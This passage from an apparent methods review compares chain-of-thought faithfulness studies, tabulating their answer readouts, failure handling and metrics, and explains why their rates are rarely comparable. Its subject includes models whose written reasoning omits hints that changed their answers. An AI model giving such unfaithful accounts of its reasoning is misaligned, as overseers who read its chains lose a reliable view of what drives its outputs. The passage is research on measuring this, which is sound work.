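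When Mehta sampled five chains per problem, Claude's rate rose to 89%. Mehta attributes this to "overthinking", but the model writes each chain separately, so a chain's chance of disagreeing with the direct answer shouldn't depend on the number sampled. The same run also reports an accuracy of 74.3%, which is impossible with 100 problems. Failed requests or unreadable replies could explain both figures if the scoring treated a missing number as a changed answer. The paper reports no failure counts, so the 89% is unsafe to use.

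### Comparing the published rates

The first table shows how the main studies obtain an answer:

| Study | Questions | Prompt for the answer | Readout | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | eight sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA | "The single, most likely answer is (" | letter probabilities | chains at temperature 0.8; rule for picking the letter not reported |
| Bentham and colleagues | the same eight | "So the right answer is (" | letter probabilities | chains at temperature 0.8; most probable letter |
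| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU-Redux, GPQA-Diamond | for R1, the start of a JSON record | letter after the prefix | answer token at temperature 0 |
| Datta and colleagues | MMLU-Pro with four options, and three other tasks | for multiple choice, the start of a JSON record | letter probabilities | most probable letter |
| Resck and colleagues | eight MMLU subjects in eight languages | original answer restored after the altered chain | probability of that answer | none when scoring |
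| Young | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | instruction to end with a single letter | written letter; extraction rule not reported | temperature 0 |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* | ARC Easy, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA | wording not reported | option label; extraction rule not reported | most probable token; each model's default sampling settings when drawing many chains per question |
| Mehta | GSM8K | "ONLY the final numeric answer", or a request for steps | written number, found by patterns | reasoning at temperature 0.7, direct answer at 0 |

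The second shows how they turn answers into a result:

| Study | What counts as the same answer | Treatment of failures | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | agreement with the answer after the full chain | a letter always results | area over the curve (AOC) |
| Bentham and colleagues | same option, judging by their results | a letter always results | same-answer rate, plain and normalised |
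| Boppana and colleagues | agreement with the final answer | letters outside the 20 likeliest tokens left out | gap between the slopes for forced answers and a text monitor |
| Datta and colleagues | same answer as after the previous sentence | a letter always results | how often the forced answer changes |
| Resck and colleagues | no rival leads by more than 0.05 | replies without a chain or a boxed answer left out | drop in probability or log-probability |
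| Young | same letter; a switch must also reach the hinted option | dropped from accuracy; effect on switches not reported | acknowledgement rate |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* | same option label | empty chains count as omitting the hint; unreadable answers not reported | share of switched chains that omit the hint |
| Mehta | same number | last number in the reply; replies with no number not reported | share of answers that change |

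Numbers from different rows are rarely comparable. Direct comparison works best within one study:

| Pair of results | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AOC on ARC Easy (0.02) and OpenBookQA (0.07), Lanham and colleagues | directly | same model, prompt and metric |
| Same-answer rates of Llama 2 13B and 70B on MMLU, Bentham and colleagues | directly | same readout and similar accuracy without reasoning, though the larger model ran at lower precision |
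| Young's 82.6% and 69.7% | directly, as a comparison of judges | same chains |
| Early forced answers in Boppana and colleagues and in Datta and colleagues | in direction only | similar readouts, but different models, questions and summaries |
| R1's 39% and 74.8% acknowledgement rates | in direction only | different hints and judges, and possibly different versions of R1 |
| Young's 69.7% and any answer-change rate | not at all | one measures disclosure, the other dependence |
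| Mehta's 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and any AOC | not at all | no partial chains, and no answer options |

Two numbers from the same question set aren't necessarily comparable. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues report an AOC of 0.02, while Zaman and Srivastava report that dots changed 45% of Gemma's answers. Both numbers are supposed to indicate how much the answer depends on the chain, but they don't show that Gemma depends on its chain about twenty times as much as the model Lanham and colleagues tested.

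The AOC first has to be converted to an answer-change rate. If agreement rises steadily along the chain, an AOC of 0.02 corresponds to about 4% of answers changing when the reasoning is removed. Bentham and colleagues measured 9% for Llama 2 70B on the same questions, also from letter probabilities. The models and prompts differ, so the gap between 4% and 9% means little, but in both cases the model rarely needed a chain of thought for ARC Easy.

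Gemma's 45% has a different denominator from Llama 2's 9%. It covers only the 1,181 questions, out of 2,376, on which a hint had changed the model's original answer and the chain omitted the hint, so the model's answers to these questions had already proved easy to change. The rate for the whole set would be 22% if the dots changed none of the other 1,195 answers and 73% if they changed all of them. Even that range would apply only to prompts containing a hint. A comparison with Llama 2 would require Gemma's answers to all 2,376 questions without a hint, both with and without the chain.
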